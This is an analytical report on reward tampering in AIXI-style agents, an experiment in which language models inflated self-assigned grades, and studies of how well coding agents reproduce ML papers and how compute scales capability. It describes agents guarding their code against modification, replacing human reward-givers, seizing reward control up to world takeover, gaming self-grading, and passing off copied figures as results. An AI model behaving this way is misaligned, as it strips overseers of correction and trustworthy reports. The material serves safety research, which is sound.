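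In the next version of the model, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In the case worked through, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while its original code runs, and 0 once the simpleton takes over. Maximising reward is then the same as keeping its code intact, so the best reward-maximiser behaves like an agent whose only aim is survival. This could make a useless robot dangerous, because people who notice the dirty kitchen will want to change its code.

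### Replacing the people who give the reward

Many agents get their reward from people. Muehlhauser and Hibbard summarize a 2011 argument by Daniel Dewey that such an agent would try to replace its human users with a mechanism that gives rewards more reliably.

An example with invented numbers shows when an agent would get more reward by replacing its users with a machine. Suppose the users give an average reward of 0.9 per step and the machine would give 1, but replacing the users takes 50 steps, during which the agent gets nothing. Over $T$ steps, the agent gets $0.9T$ if it leaves the users alone and $T - 50$ if it replaces them. The two totals are equal at 500 steps. An agent that plans 100 steps ahead would therefore leave its users alone, while one that plans 10,000 steps ahead would replace them to get 9,950 instead of 9,000. This assumes that the agent can replace its users and that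 nobody stops it.

Dewey's remedy was a "value learner", an agent that tries to satisfy preferences it doesn't know at the start. Its designers specify what counts as evidence about those preferences, and it no longer aims to maximize reward. Hibbard proposed defining an agent's utility in terms of its own model of the world. A cleaning robot built this way would judge an action by whether the floor will be clean, and would predict that editing the sensor leaves the floor dirty. Hibbard got the idea from people, most of whom avoid addictive drugs because they expect addiction to change their motives in ways they now think are bad. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives design principles that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. Mathematics can therefore be used to find a flaw in a class of designs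 and also to find some ways to avoid it.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, asked what an agent would believe about its goal if it had to learn the goal from reward. Suppose the agent is a cleaning robot whose owner rates its work each evening on a tablet. Every rating so far fits both the hypothesis that the robot gets reward for a clean house and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the tablet sends. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the tablet hypothesis, because the robot sees only the reward that arrives. But it can test the clean-house hypothesis by entering a rating itself.

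From there they argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward. The argument has six assumptions, which in terms of the robot are roughly these:

1. The robot is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, so it will think of the tablet.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning something new, and acts rationally on them.
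3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the clean-house hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other is cheap, whichever of them is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some feat (such as getting permanent control of the tablet), a robot with enough possible actions can probably achieve it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win, including a struggle with people who want the tablet back.

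The robot can have reason to test the tablet hypothesis even if it thinks the hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, that honest work earns 0.9 a day, and that entering its own ratings would earn 1. A failed test loses about one day's reward. A successful test gains 0.1 a day from then on, so testing is worthwhile if the robot looks more than about 900 days ahead.

Taking over a tablet is far from a catastrophe, but the agent would have a reason to go further because people might take the tablet back at any time. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the agent takes over the world, neutralises everybody who could threaten its control, and then gives itself maximal reward permanently. The argument doesn't require malice, but it depends very heavily on the last two assumptions.

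The best-known criticism is of something the assumption about forming hypotheses takes for granted. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI safety researchers, accept that an advanced agent could work out where reward comes from, but deny that it must therefore want reward. In their view, reward during training strengthens whatever processes in the network came before it, and these may produce an agent that cares about clean floors, or about something odder. Such an agent might understand the tablet perfectly without having any interest in it.

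Cohen answers that some tasks can't be done this way. An agent given a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each, can succeed only by working out what earns points and then pursuing that. This seems right about the games. It's less clear that an agent that pursues points in a game would pursue them everywhere else, and Turner and Pope can reply that it pursues the score for some further reason. Cohen thinks the further reason makes no difference if the behaviour is the same.

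The criticism is also less reassuring than it seems. Pope has remarked that an AI with its own goals would probably still want control of the reward button, to stop anyone from using it to change those goals.

Other assumptions fail for particular designs. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only seen chessboards might well be biased against hypotheses about the computer that runs the games. Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches to avoiding the problem, along with their worries about each. Myopia means that the agent plans only a short way ahead, so even a test with little downside isn't worth running. Imitation learning has the agent copy people. Quantilization has it choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. The other two are risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers what people want from what they do. Any of these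 may make an agent safer, but Cohen suspects that several also make it less capable, which would tempt developers to leave them out.

### The choice of prior

An agent's *prior* is the set of weights it gives its hypotheses before it has seen anything. The prior has hardly mattered in the results so far. AIXI's prior depends on the lengths of programs, which depend on the language they are written in. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors in pure prediction, but it can matter enormously for an agent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that some priors make AIXI behave absurdly.

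Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" from any rule for choosing actions that a program can follow, such as "do nothing". They describe a world that looks ordinary while the agent obeys the rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent disobeys, a state they call hell. The prior assigns this world a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the usual mixture of all computable worlds a weight of only $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is small.

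While the agent obeys, the two predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence ever counts against hell. The agent's belief in it stays at $\tfrac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$. Disobeying can therefore be worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 < \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, so it expects less than 0.01 from disobeying. If it expects even 0.02 from doing nothing, it will do nothing, and it will never learn that it could have done better.

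A second construction, the "indifference prior", works for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Under this prior, it is as if the agent's controls had been randomly rewired, with every wiring equally likely, so pressing "left" is as likely to have the effect of "right" as of "left". No action is then better than any other, so what AIXI does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

AIXI may seize its reward signal or sit still for ever, depending on its prior, so any claim about what AIXI would do has to specify the prior. The dogmatic prior also undermines a step in Ring and Orseau's argument, since an agent that avoids trying anything new will not discover a delusion box. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory", though they thought it might still serve as a gold standard for AI.

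How much this matters depends on how contrived the priors are. The prior behind the indifference result requires a programming language in which every program is longer than the agent's lifetime, and Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural programming language for this purpose, so one can't simply rule out the strange ones. Adding some deliberate exploration to the agent reduces the problem. The results weaken claims about AIXI itself much more than they weaken the claim that an agent will fake its reward if it wants reward and has already found a reliable way to do so.

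### Reward hacking as a test

Programs that run can test that narrower claim. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a well-known case from 2017, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. *Wireheading* is the special case in which the agent tampers with the measurement itself.

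*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes one built to illustrate wireheading. The example makes the theory easier to picture, but it isn't much of a test because the programmer designed it to show wireheading.

Before running their experiment, Africa and Ting (2025) proved a simple result in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* If one action always yields the maximum reward of 1, and honest work yields at most some smaller amount $r$, then a reward-maximiser gives up at least $1 - r$ in reward at any step where it chooses honest work. This is Ring and Orseau's argument applied to an agent that is already certain its delusion box yields the maximum reward.

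They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In each of 500 rounds, the model answered, received a reward, and had its weights adjusted to make answers with above-average reward more likely.

The experiment had three versions. In the control version, the reward was an outside measure of how good the answer was. In the "selfgrade" version, the model graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward. The "honest" version used the same self-grading prompt, but the reward was the outside measure, whatever grade the model gave. Comparing the last two versions separates the effect of controlling the reward from the effect of being asked for a grade.

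In the control version of the summary task, Llama's reward and accuracy both ended at about 0.20. When its reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, it learned to give poor summaries high grades, and its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05.

Only part of this came from the incentive. On summaries, the gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 in the selfgrade version and about 0.55 in the honest version, where inflating the grade earned nothing. The difference, roughly 0.37, can be attributed to control over the reward. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the selfgrade gap was only about 0.20, and the honest version showed little or no inflation.

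Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that this version neither rewarded nor penalized correct answers, so training put no particular pressure on the model to lose a skill it already had.

The results match the theory in one respect. The theory predicts that when a learner controls its own reward signal, the signal will rise whether or not the work improves, and this happened. It also predicts that removing that control removes the incentive, and the honest version supports this.

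Beyond that, the experiment only resembles the theory. Ring and Orseau's agent discovers its box, looks ahead and chooses to fake its reward. Africa and Ting gave the models their box. The models may have planned nothing, because the training method would reinforce high grades in any case, which is how Turner and Pope say reward works. The models also had no opportunity to protect their code or replace a human grader, so the experiment can't show whether they would have tried. Both models were small by 2026 standards. Africa and Ting think larger ones might resist inflating their grades, or might do it more subtly, even without a direct reward, to influence whether people deploy them.

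The gripper resembles the theory even less. Its camera worked as intended, but the designers were wrong to rely on what it showed. A second camera might have fixed that. Better scoring doesn't help with an agent that writes its own score, so the designers have to prevent it from changing the score.

### Do models with infinite compute misdirect research?

Some researchers think AIXI is the wrong place to look for the dangers of real systems, which have limited computing power and are part of the world they act in. A model that leaves out both facts may hide the problems they cause. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of an agent that is part of its world and, while working on a problem, creates a subsystem that is good at pursuing a goal of its own. The subsystem may then work against the agent. AIXI considers every possibility directly and never needs to create such a subsystem, so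 studying its equation would not reveal this danger.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard answered a milder version of the objection, that approximating AIXI is not a promising way to build human-level AI. They allowed that this might be true, but they valued AIXI because its definition is complete enough for people to prove things about whole classes of agents, while testing can examine only systems that exist. They compared this to the computer scientist Butler Lampson's 1973 work on the "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Lampson used theoretical models to identify the problem, and computer security researchers then worked on it.

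Reward faking is a fair example in favor of starting with mathematics. Ring and Orseau described it, and indicated which part of the design to change, fourteen years before Africa and Ting produced it in a language model. But engineers found the gripper's trick without AIXI, and they would probably have learned about self-grading the same way. Learning by running the system is tolerable when the result is a bad summary. The case for doing the mathematics first rests on agents so capable that nobody would want to discover the problem by running them. For those agents, though, the least certain assumptions, such as whether they will want reward at all, are ones that AIXI's equation settles by definition.

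## How a written design becomes a working program

Unlike AIXI's definition, most AI papers describe methods that their authors have already run. Anyone else who wants to run such a method has to turn the description back into a program. The difficulty of doing this affects the probability that somebody builds the system, which is the first factor in the earlier product.

### What a paper leaves out

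A machine learning paper usually gives the main equations, a description of the network and some tables of results, but it rarely records every choice behind them. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, mention that even a paper's source files may omit the exact training examples, the conventions for preparing the data and the random seeds. Seeds are the numbers from which a program generates its "random" choices, such as a network's starting weights.

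How the data is prepared can determine whether a method works. Suppose a paper describes a network that recognises nuisance calls from recordings, and the researchers cut the silence from the start of each recording without mentioning it. A programmer who leaves the silence in might get a network that classifies calls by how long the caller waits before speaking.

That program would run normally but produce a disappointing number, which makes the omission hard to find. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, point out that a discrepancy may appear only after hours of work, and that its cause may be a misreading of the paper, the data, the model, the training settings, the computer system or some combination of these. Experienced researchers have hunches about where to look first. They learned most of these by making the same mistakes,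 and few would think to include them in a paper. Skill that a design needs but its description doesn't contain is usually called *tacit knowledge*.

If a design is dangerous, the gap between the written design and a working program gives some protection. Someone who wants to misuse a published method but can't debug it has to learn how or recruit someone who can. Nobody planned this safeguard, and it hinders people with good intentions just as much.

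### A bomb on paper

Nuclear weapons are a historical comparison, because governments worried early on about what people could do with published physics. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design one using only unclassified sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be next to get the bomb.

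According to the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists had a credible bomb design after about three years of part-time work. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them the bomb, if built, would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

Nobody built the bomb that two students designed in the Nth Country Experiment. A 2003 newspaper headline described them as building an atomic bomb, but the blog post *Weekly Document 8: Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) objects that they did not, and that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the material and assembling the device. An appendix to the experiment's report estimated that a plant to make the material would cost about $60 million and need a staff of several hundred.

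Frank placed the three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They could also use the laboratory's computers, and unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a design on paper contains much less than the knowledge needed to make a bomb, and that people hold the rest. They argued that if one generation of designers retired without training another, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention.

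The best evidence in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* comes from attempts to copy the bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

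A lack of tacit knowledge only partly explains these delays. Even with every necessary skill, the Soviet Union would still have had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war. Mackenzie and Spinardi also conceded that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. But the experiment in California doesn't refute their argument, because it stopped before the stage where most of the practical skill would have mattered.

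Its managers evidently took tacit knowledge seriously. They let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer through a facial expression.

### How software differs

In an article quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, Spinardi and MacKenzie define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy by impersonal means, "such as in written documents or computer files". A working program is explicit knowledge, like the blueprint for a bomb but unlike the bomb itself.

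A programmer who passes on a complete set of code also passes on much of the skill that went into it. When a programmer works out that the silence at the start of each call must be removed, the fix is one more line of code. Everyone who later copies the file benefits, including people who never knew there was a problem. Fuchs, by contrast, could pass on a description of the bomb but not the skill of the people who had made it.

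Mistakes are also easier to recover from. A failed training run wastes electricity and an afternoon, but the programmer can change one setting and try again. Very large systems are the exception, because each attempt needs so much compute that few organisations can afford many failures.

Software also undermines the argument about uninvention in a way that would have been hard to foresee in 1995. Language models have learned from a great deal of code and from discussions of what went wrong with it. To the extent that a model can debug an unfamiliar program, its weights preserve some of the skill that used to exist only in people and could be lost when they retired. Researchers can measure how much of this skill the models have, and several groups have tried.

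### One researcher and 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) shows how large the gap between a written design and a working program was before AI agents could help. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. A paper generally counted as reproduced if the new program confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

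The usual trouble with the other 93 papers was ambiguous notation, a missing step, or a "minor" setting that mattered a great deal. Raff rarely suspected that their results were false. Some papers gave a formula but not its gradient, which the program needs to adjust the weights, and Raff's own derivation didn't always reproduce the results.

Raff asked the authors for help with 50 papers he was trying to reproduce. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and with 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. He cautions that a reply may also have helped by raising his morale.

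Excluding the 26 papers whose authors replied, Raff reproduced 140 of the remaining 229, or 61%. This is a rough estimate of how often a paper can be reproduced from its text alone. It is probably too high for a typical paper, because Raff chose the papers, and many described well-known algorithms that lecture notes also explained.

Papers were harder to reproduce if they had more equations per page or concentrated on theory rather than experiments. Every paper in the study reported tests of its method, so a design that exists only as mathematics would presumably be even harder to reproduce. Raff also never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, despite having access to one. The most capable AI systems all need clusters, so the 63.5% success rate may be much too high for them.

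The longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, so Raff proposed asking how long a paper "survives" attempts to reproduce it, citing the people who were then trying to recreate OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Time is a better measure of protection than a yes or no, because a missing detail delays people, and the length of the delay depends on who they are and what tools they have.

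### Agents as implementers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents (language models that can write and run code) 20 prominent papers from a 2024 machine learning conference and asked them to reproduce the experiments from scratch. The agents could search the web but could not use the authors' code. They also received a note with clarifications from the authors, so they had more to work from than the published paper.

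For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors wrote a *rubric*, a tree of requirements divided into smaller and smaller ones. The 20 rubrics end in 8,316 items, each graded pass or fail. A submission passes a code item if it appears to contain a correct version of some part of the method, an execution item if that part ran, and a result item if the outcome agrees with the paper. The final score is a weighted average.

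The researchers ran each submission from the beginning on a clean machine to check execution and results. Grading by hand took tens of hours per paper, so they used a language model, o3-mini, as the judge. Its decisions scored 0.83 when compared with those of human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The best agent in the main test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models were below 10%. Most of the models tended to stop early, treating the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable. When the researchers removed the option of stopping, o1's score rose to 24.4%.

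The researchers also recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working on one. Three people attempted each paper, and only the best attempt counted. On three of the papers, the experts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it hardly improved after the first hour, and the experts overtook it after about a day.

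Even the experts, who had clarifications from the authors, were therefore far from a complete reproduction after more than a working week. Some would no doubt have got further with more time, but an agent's low score does not mean a person would have found the job easy.

### From 21% to 93%

Sixteen months later, in August 2026, the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published a model card (a page of technical information about a model) for Qwen3.8. It listed PaperBench scores of 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8, 88.8 for Claude Fable 5, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.0 for Qwen3.8-Max. A reader comparing these scores with the original 21% might conclude that agents could now reproduce almost any paper.

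These scores come from different tests. According to a footnote, the Qwen team used PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that counts only the code items and has the judge read the code without anyone running it. o1 had already scored 43.4% on this variant in 2025, so the right comparison is between 43.4% and 93.0%, although those two results also came from different judges and slightly different agent software. The improvement is still large, but some of it may come from memorization, since most of the original code is online and newer models may have seen it in training.

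Starace and colleagues had warned that results on the variant were only weakly related to results on the full test. The line they fitted to o1's scores was

$$\text{full score} \approx 0.45 \times \text{Code-Dev score} + 0.05$$

which turns 93% into about 47%. One shouldn't take that figure seriously, because it applies a weak relationship in one old model to much better ones. It does suggest how little a high Code-Dev score may imply.

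Chen and colleagues ran the full test on newer models in 2026. GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's own coding software, scored 29.5%. The best result, 33.7%, came from their own system, in which several agents share a workspace and record what they have tried for one another. Agents had therefore improved from 21% to about 34% on the full test. Chen and colleagues tested none of the models on Alibaba's list, and a stronger model might do better. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are neighbouring models from the same company, so progress is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 29.5% and 90.5%.

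### One number per paper

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark with a much stricter standard. It uses one result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agent had to obtain that number, within a tolerance, from an experiment it had run itself. The researchers chose the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's main claim, and gave the agent ample computing time for it.

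The papers fell into three groups according to what their authors had released, and the results differed accordingly:

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The 15% rate, which amounts to five papers, came from Muse Spark 1.2. The other two rates came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which succeeded on only four papers without code. The remaining agents used Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the test included none of the strongest models. Each agent had one attempt per paper.

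Missing details cannot explain most of these failures. The researchers had checked that nothing essential was missing in the first group, but the best agent still failed on 59% of the papers. The drop in success rate between groups is a fairer measure of how much missing details matter. DeepSeek's agent fell from 41% with everything released to 12% without code. Chance would not easily explain a drop that large, but the groups contain different papers, and some may be harder.

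The agents did not run out of computing time either. Failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper, and the agents did this most often when they had no code to start from. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method did check. An experienced researcher would have checked without being told, so this looks like tacit knowledge that the weaker models lacked, though it is easy to write down.

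### Why the scores are so far apart

A single imaginary attempt can produce all three kinds of score. Suppose a rubric gives half its weight to code, a fifth to execution and the rest to results. An agent writes 90% of the code correctly, gets half of the experiments to run and matches none of the results. Its score on the full PaperBench test is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.55$$

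or 55%. On Code-Dev it scores 90%, and on RECLAIM it fails.

Small chances of error also add up. If a result depends on 20 pieces of code and each has a 93% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.93^{20}$, or about 23%. Real errors are neither independent nor equally serious, but this is roughly why code that looks nearly perfect can give the wrong answer.

A program can fall short even when nobody has made an error. In 76 of the 400 attempts on RECLAIM, the agent carried out the method faithfully but missed the target. A different random seed or type of processor might explain some of these misses, but Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell because they had no human attempts for comparison.

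For somebody who wants to build a dangerous system, Code-Dev scores overstate how often agents succeed, because code that looks right may not work, and RECLAIM scores understate it, because a system that reaches 76% instead of 79% may still do the job. Among papers that came with code but no weights, the two best agents got at least a partial result on about two thirds and full success on 27% or fewer. The rate of useful reproduction is probably somewhere between those two figures.

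### Stronger agents and better habits

Some agents have done much better than those in RECLAIM. Hans and Bilionis gave coding agents four papers on machine learning for science and barred them from using the papers' original code. The agents had to list every claim they meant to reproduce, record in advance what would count as success, and link each result to the run that produced it. A separate program prevented the job from being marked complete until the records were in order. The agents made three independent attempts at each paper. All twelve attempts finished, with all 158 claims matched.

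RECLAIM's result was close to the opposite, partly because of the required checks. Hans and Bilionis report that without them, agents often stopped partway and could pass off a figure copied from the paper as their own result. But the agents also decided which claims to list and how closely their results had to match. Three of the four papers were from 2016 or 2017, which is fairly old for the field, and the models may have seen code from the many imitators of the best-known ones. The experiment shows that agents can do this well under favourable conditions, but it doesn't give a success rate for an obscure paper from last month.

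The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge provides a broader sample. In it, 1,221 people used coding agents to try to reproduce papers from a leading conference. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, warned that many papers come without code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, verified at least one claim in 51% of them, and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Many attempts were small in scale, so the 12% probably reflects limited effort as well as missing details.

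There is also evidence that agents handle the engineering in research better than the open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions from two unpublished papers to agents using Claude Opus 4.8, each with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The original authors, who acted as reviewers, firmly rejected both resulting papers. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

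Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an agent's work. These agents could implement an idea but struggled to find a good one. If that pattern holds, unbuilt designs matter because a published design supplies the idea. As agents get better at engineering, a written design would supply a larger share of what they still can't do themselves.

### How much protection is left

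Most AI papers are released with code, which removes the protection that secrecy would provide. Salunkhe and colleagues had an agent verify the releases of 687 conference papers. Of these, 77% came with code, and a third came with code, data and weights. Only 13% had usable data but no code. Someone may still have trouble running the released code, but seldom because the details are secret.

When there is no code, missing details still stop many attempts, at least by weaker agents, but they don't stop a determined person who can keep trying. An attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12 on average. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. The true figure must be lower, because the same agent is likely to fail every time if the paper omits an essential step. But the person can also use a better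 model or write to the authors, and can tell which attempt worked by comparing its results with those in the paper. After one success, that person can put the code online so that nobody else has to repeat the work.

The gap between a written design and a working program gives more protection against copying when the system is expensive. RECLAIM included 12 papers in its most expensive category, which allowed up to 96 hours on a single high-end chip. The four agents made 48 attempts at them and succeeded once, using only 6% of the time they had. Even the full 96 hours is tiny compared with the computing needed to train a leading model. Companies that train such models publish few of the details, so an outsider would have to rediscover them through expensive experiments.

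AIXI is harder to judge. Its equation omits far more than settings and data preparation, because anyone who wants to run something like it must first invent a working approximation. That work is research, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did research badly. But the study's research questions had no automatic score, and Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already beaten human experts on some research tasks that have one. Anyone can score an approximation to AIXI by letting it play games and counting the points, so the search for a better one may be closer to the research that agents do well.

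## How compute turns a program into a capable system

Someone who has a working program for a neural network still has to train it. In RECLAIM, the training ran on one chip for at most four days. The systems that now write software and prove theorems needed enormously more compute, although their developers started from a design that anyone can train at small scale in about a day.

### The same design at two scales

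That design is the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 for translating between languages. Older networks read a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute used to train every model in the 2017 paper, including those trained only for comparison, and got about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The Google researchers did all of this training on one machine with eight chips.

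Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the resources behind AI, puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is about 12.5 million times as much. Suppose one chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, manages in practice. To do $10^{26}$ FLOP, a figure that also appears in some laws, it needs

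$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ years}$$

At an assumed rent of \$2 per chip per hour, the comparison looks like this:

| Training | FLOP | One chip | 100,000 chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models in the 2017 paper | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | 28 hours | 1 second | \$56 |
| A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ | 7,900 years | 29 days | \$140 million |
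| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 40,000 years | 145 days | \$690 million |

The times for 100,000 chips assume that the work divides perfectly, which it never does.

Extra training compute allows for a bigger network, more training text, or both. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses a standard estimate, $C \approx 6ND$, where $C$ is the training compute, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A network with $10^{11}$ weights that trains on $10^{13}$ tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

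Researchers measure the result by the *loss*, which is high when the network predicts the next token badly. Loss falls with compute along a fairly regular curve:

$$L(C) = L_0 + a\,C^{-b}$$

No amount of training removes $L_0$, because text is partly unpredictable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured $b$ of 0.093 for small Transformers. Halving the avoidable part of the loss therefore takes $2^{1/0.093}$, or about 1,700, times as much compute. If the same curve held from the 2017 paper's total compute to Grok 4's, the avoidable loss would fall by a factor of only about 4.6.

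The drop in loss from using 12.5 million times the compute matters more than its size suggests, because most words are easy to predict and the remaining loss comes disproportionately from the hard ones. In a mathematics textbook, grammar and familiar phrases are enough to predict most of the text, but a network more or less has to do the calculation to predict the number at the end of a worked example. Kaplan, the chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after this stage of training.

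Scale also affects which methods are worth using. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that training a model to reason or to follow human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time with a small model like GPT-2, from 2019, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone who tried reasoning training on GPT-2 and saw no effect might have concluded that the method was harmless.

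Compute doesn't turn every design into a capable system. Making a computer a thousand times faster barely helps AIXItl, and a network that learns only from recordings of nuisance calls would still be a call filter after $10^{26}$ FLOP. The Transformer is unusual because people can keep giving it more varied text and it keeps improving.

### Neural networks before and after 2012

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with about 10,000 weights to read handwritten digits, using about 7,300 images. The network worked well, and banks later used its successors to read cheques. Most computer vision researchers still preferred other methods for the next two decades.

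In 2012, three researchers in Toronto entered AlexNet, a network of the same general kind, in a competition to recognise a thousand types of object in photographs. It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Given five guesses, it missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. Within a few years almost everyone in the field had switched to neural networks.

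AlexNet trained for about six days on two video-game graphics cards, using roughly $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. A 1989 workstation that did three million operations a second would have needed about five thousand years for the same training, not far from the 7,900 years that one chip today would need for $10^{26}$ FLOP. Anyone who said in 1989 that such a network posed no risk because nobody could train it would have been right for only about twenty years.

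The data and the network design had changed along with the hardware. The photographs came from a collection that did not exist before 2009 and would have been very hard to assemble before people put their pictures on the internet. AlexNet also used some newer techniques, such as simpler arithmetic in each unit of the network, which made training faster, so the 1989 design with more compute would not have done quite as well. Nobody can say exactly how much of the delay was due to hardware, data or design.

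Some parts of current language models are nearly as old. In a *mixture of experts*, a network contains many specialised parts and a small router picks one or two of them for each token, so the network can have far more weights without doing much more arithmetic. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trace the idea to 1991. They think it helps most in runs above about $10^{23}$ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from 2024, uses it.

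These cases weaken one of the sceptic's arguments on LessWrong, that programs like AIXI's cut-down versions have existed for years without destroying the world. Neural networks had also existed for years by 2011. The cases don't show that any given neglected design will become powerful. People write histories of the designs that succeeded, but most old designs that needed more compute than anybody had are still useless.

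### Algorithmic progress

By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute than in 2012, according to a study that Gundlach and colleagues cite. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed for a given level of capability. Here, the compute needed fell about 1.7-fold a year on average, since $44^{1/7} \approx 1.7$.

Language models seem to have improved faster. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute they need for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that continued, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would need, after four years,

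$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^4} = \frac{10^{26}}{81} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This would still take one chip 98 years, but a thousand chips would take five weeks, and renting them would cost \$1.7 million instead of \$140 million. A university or a moderately rich criminal could afford that.

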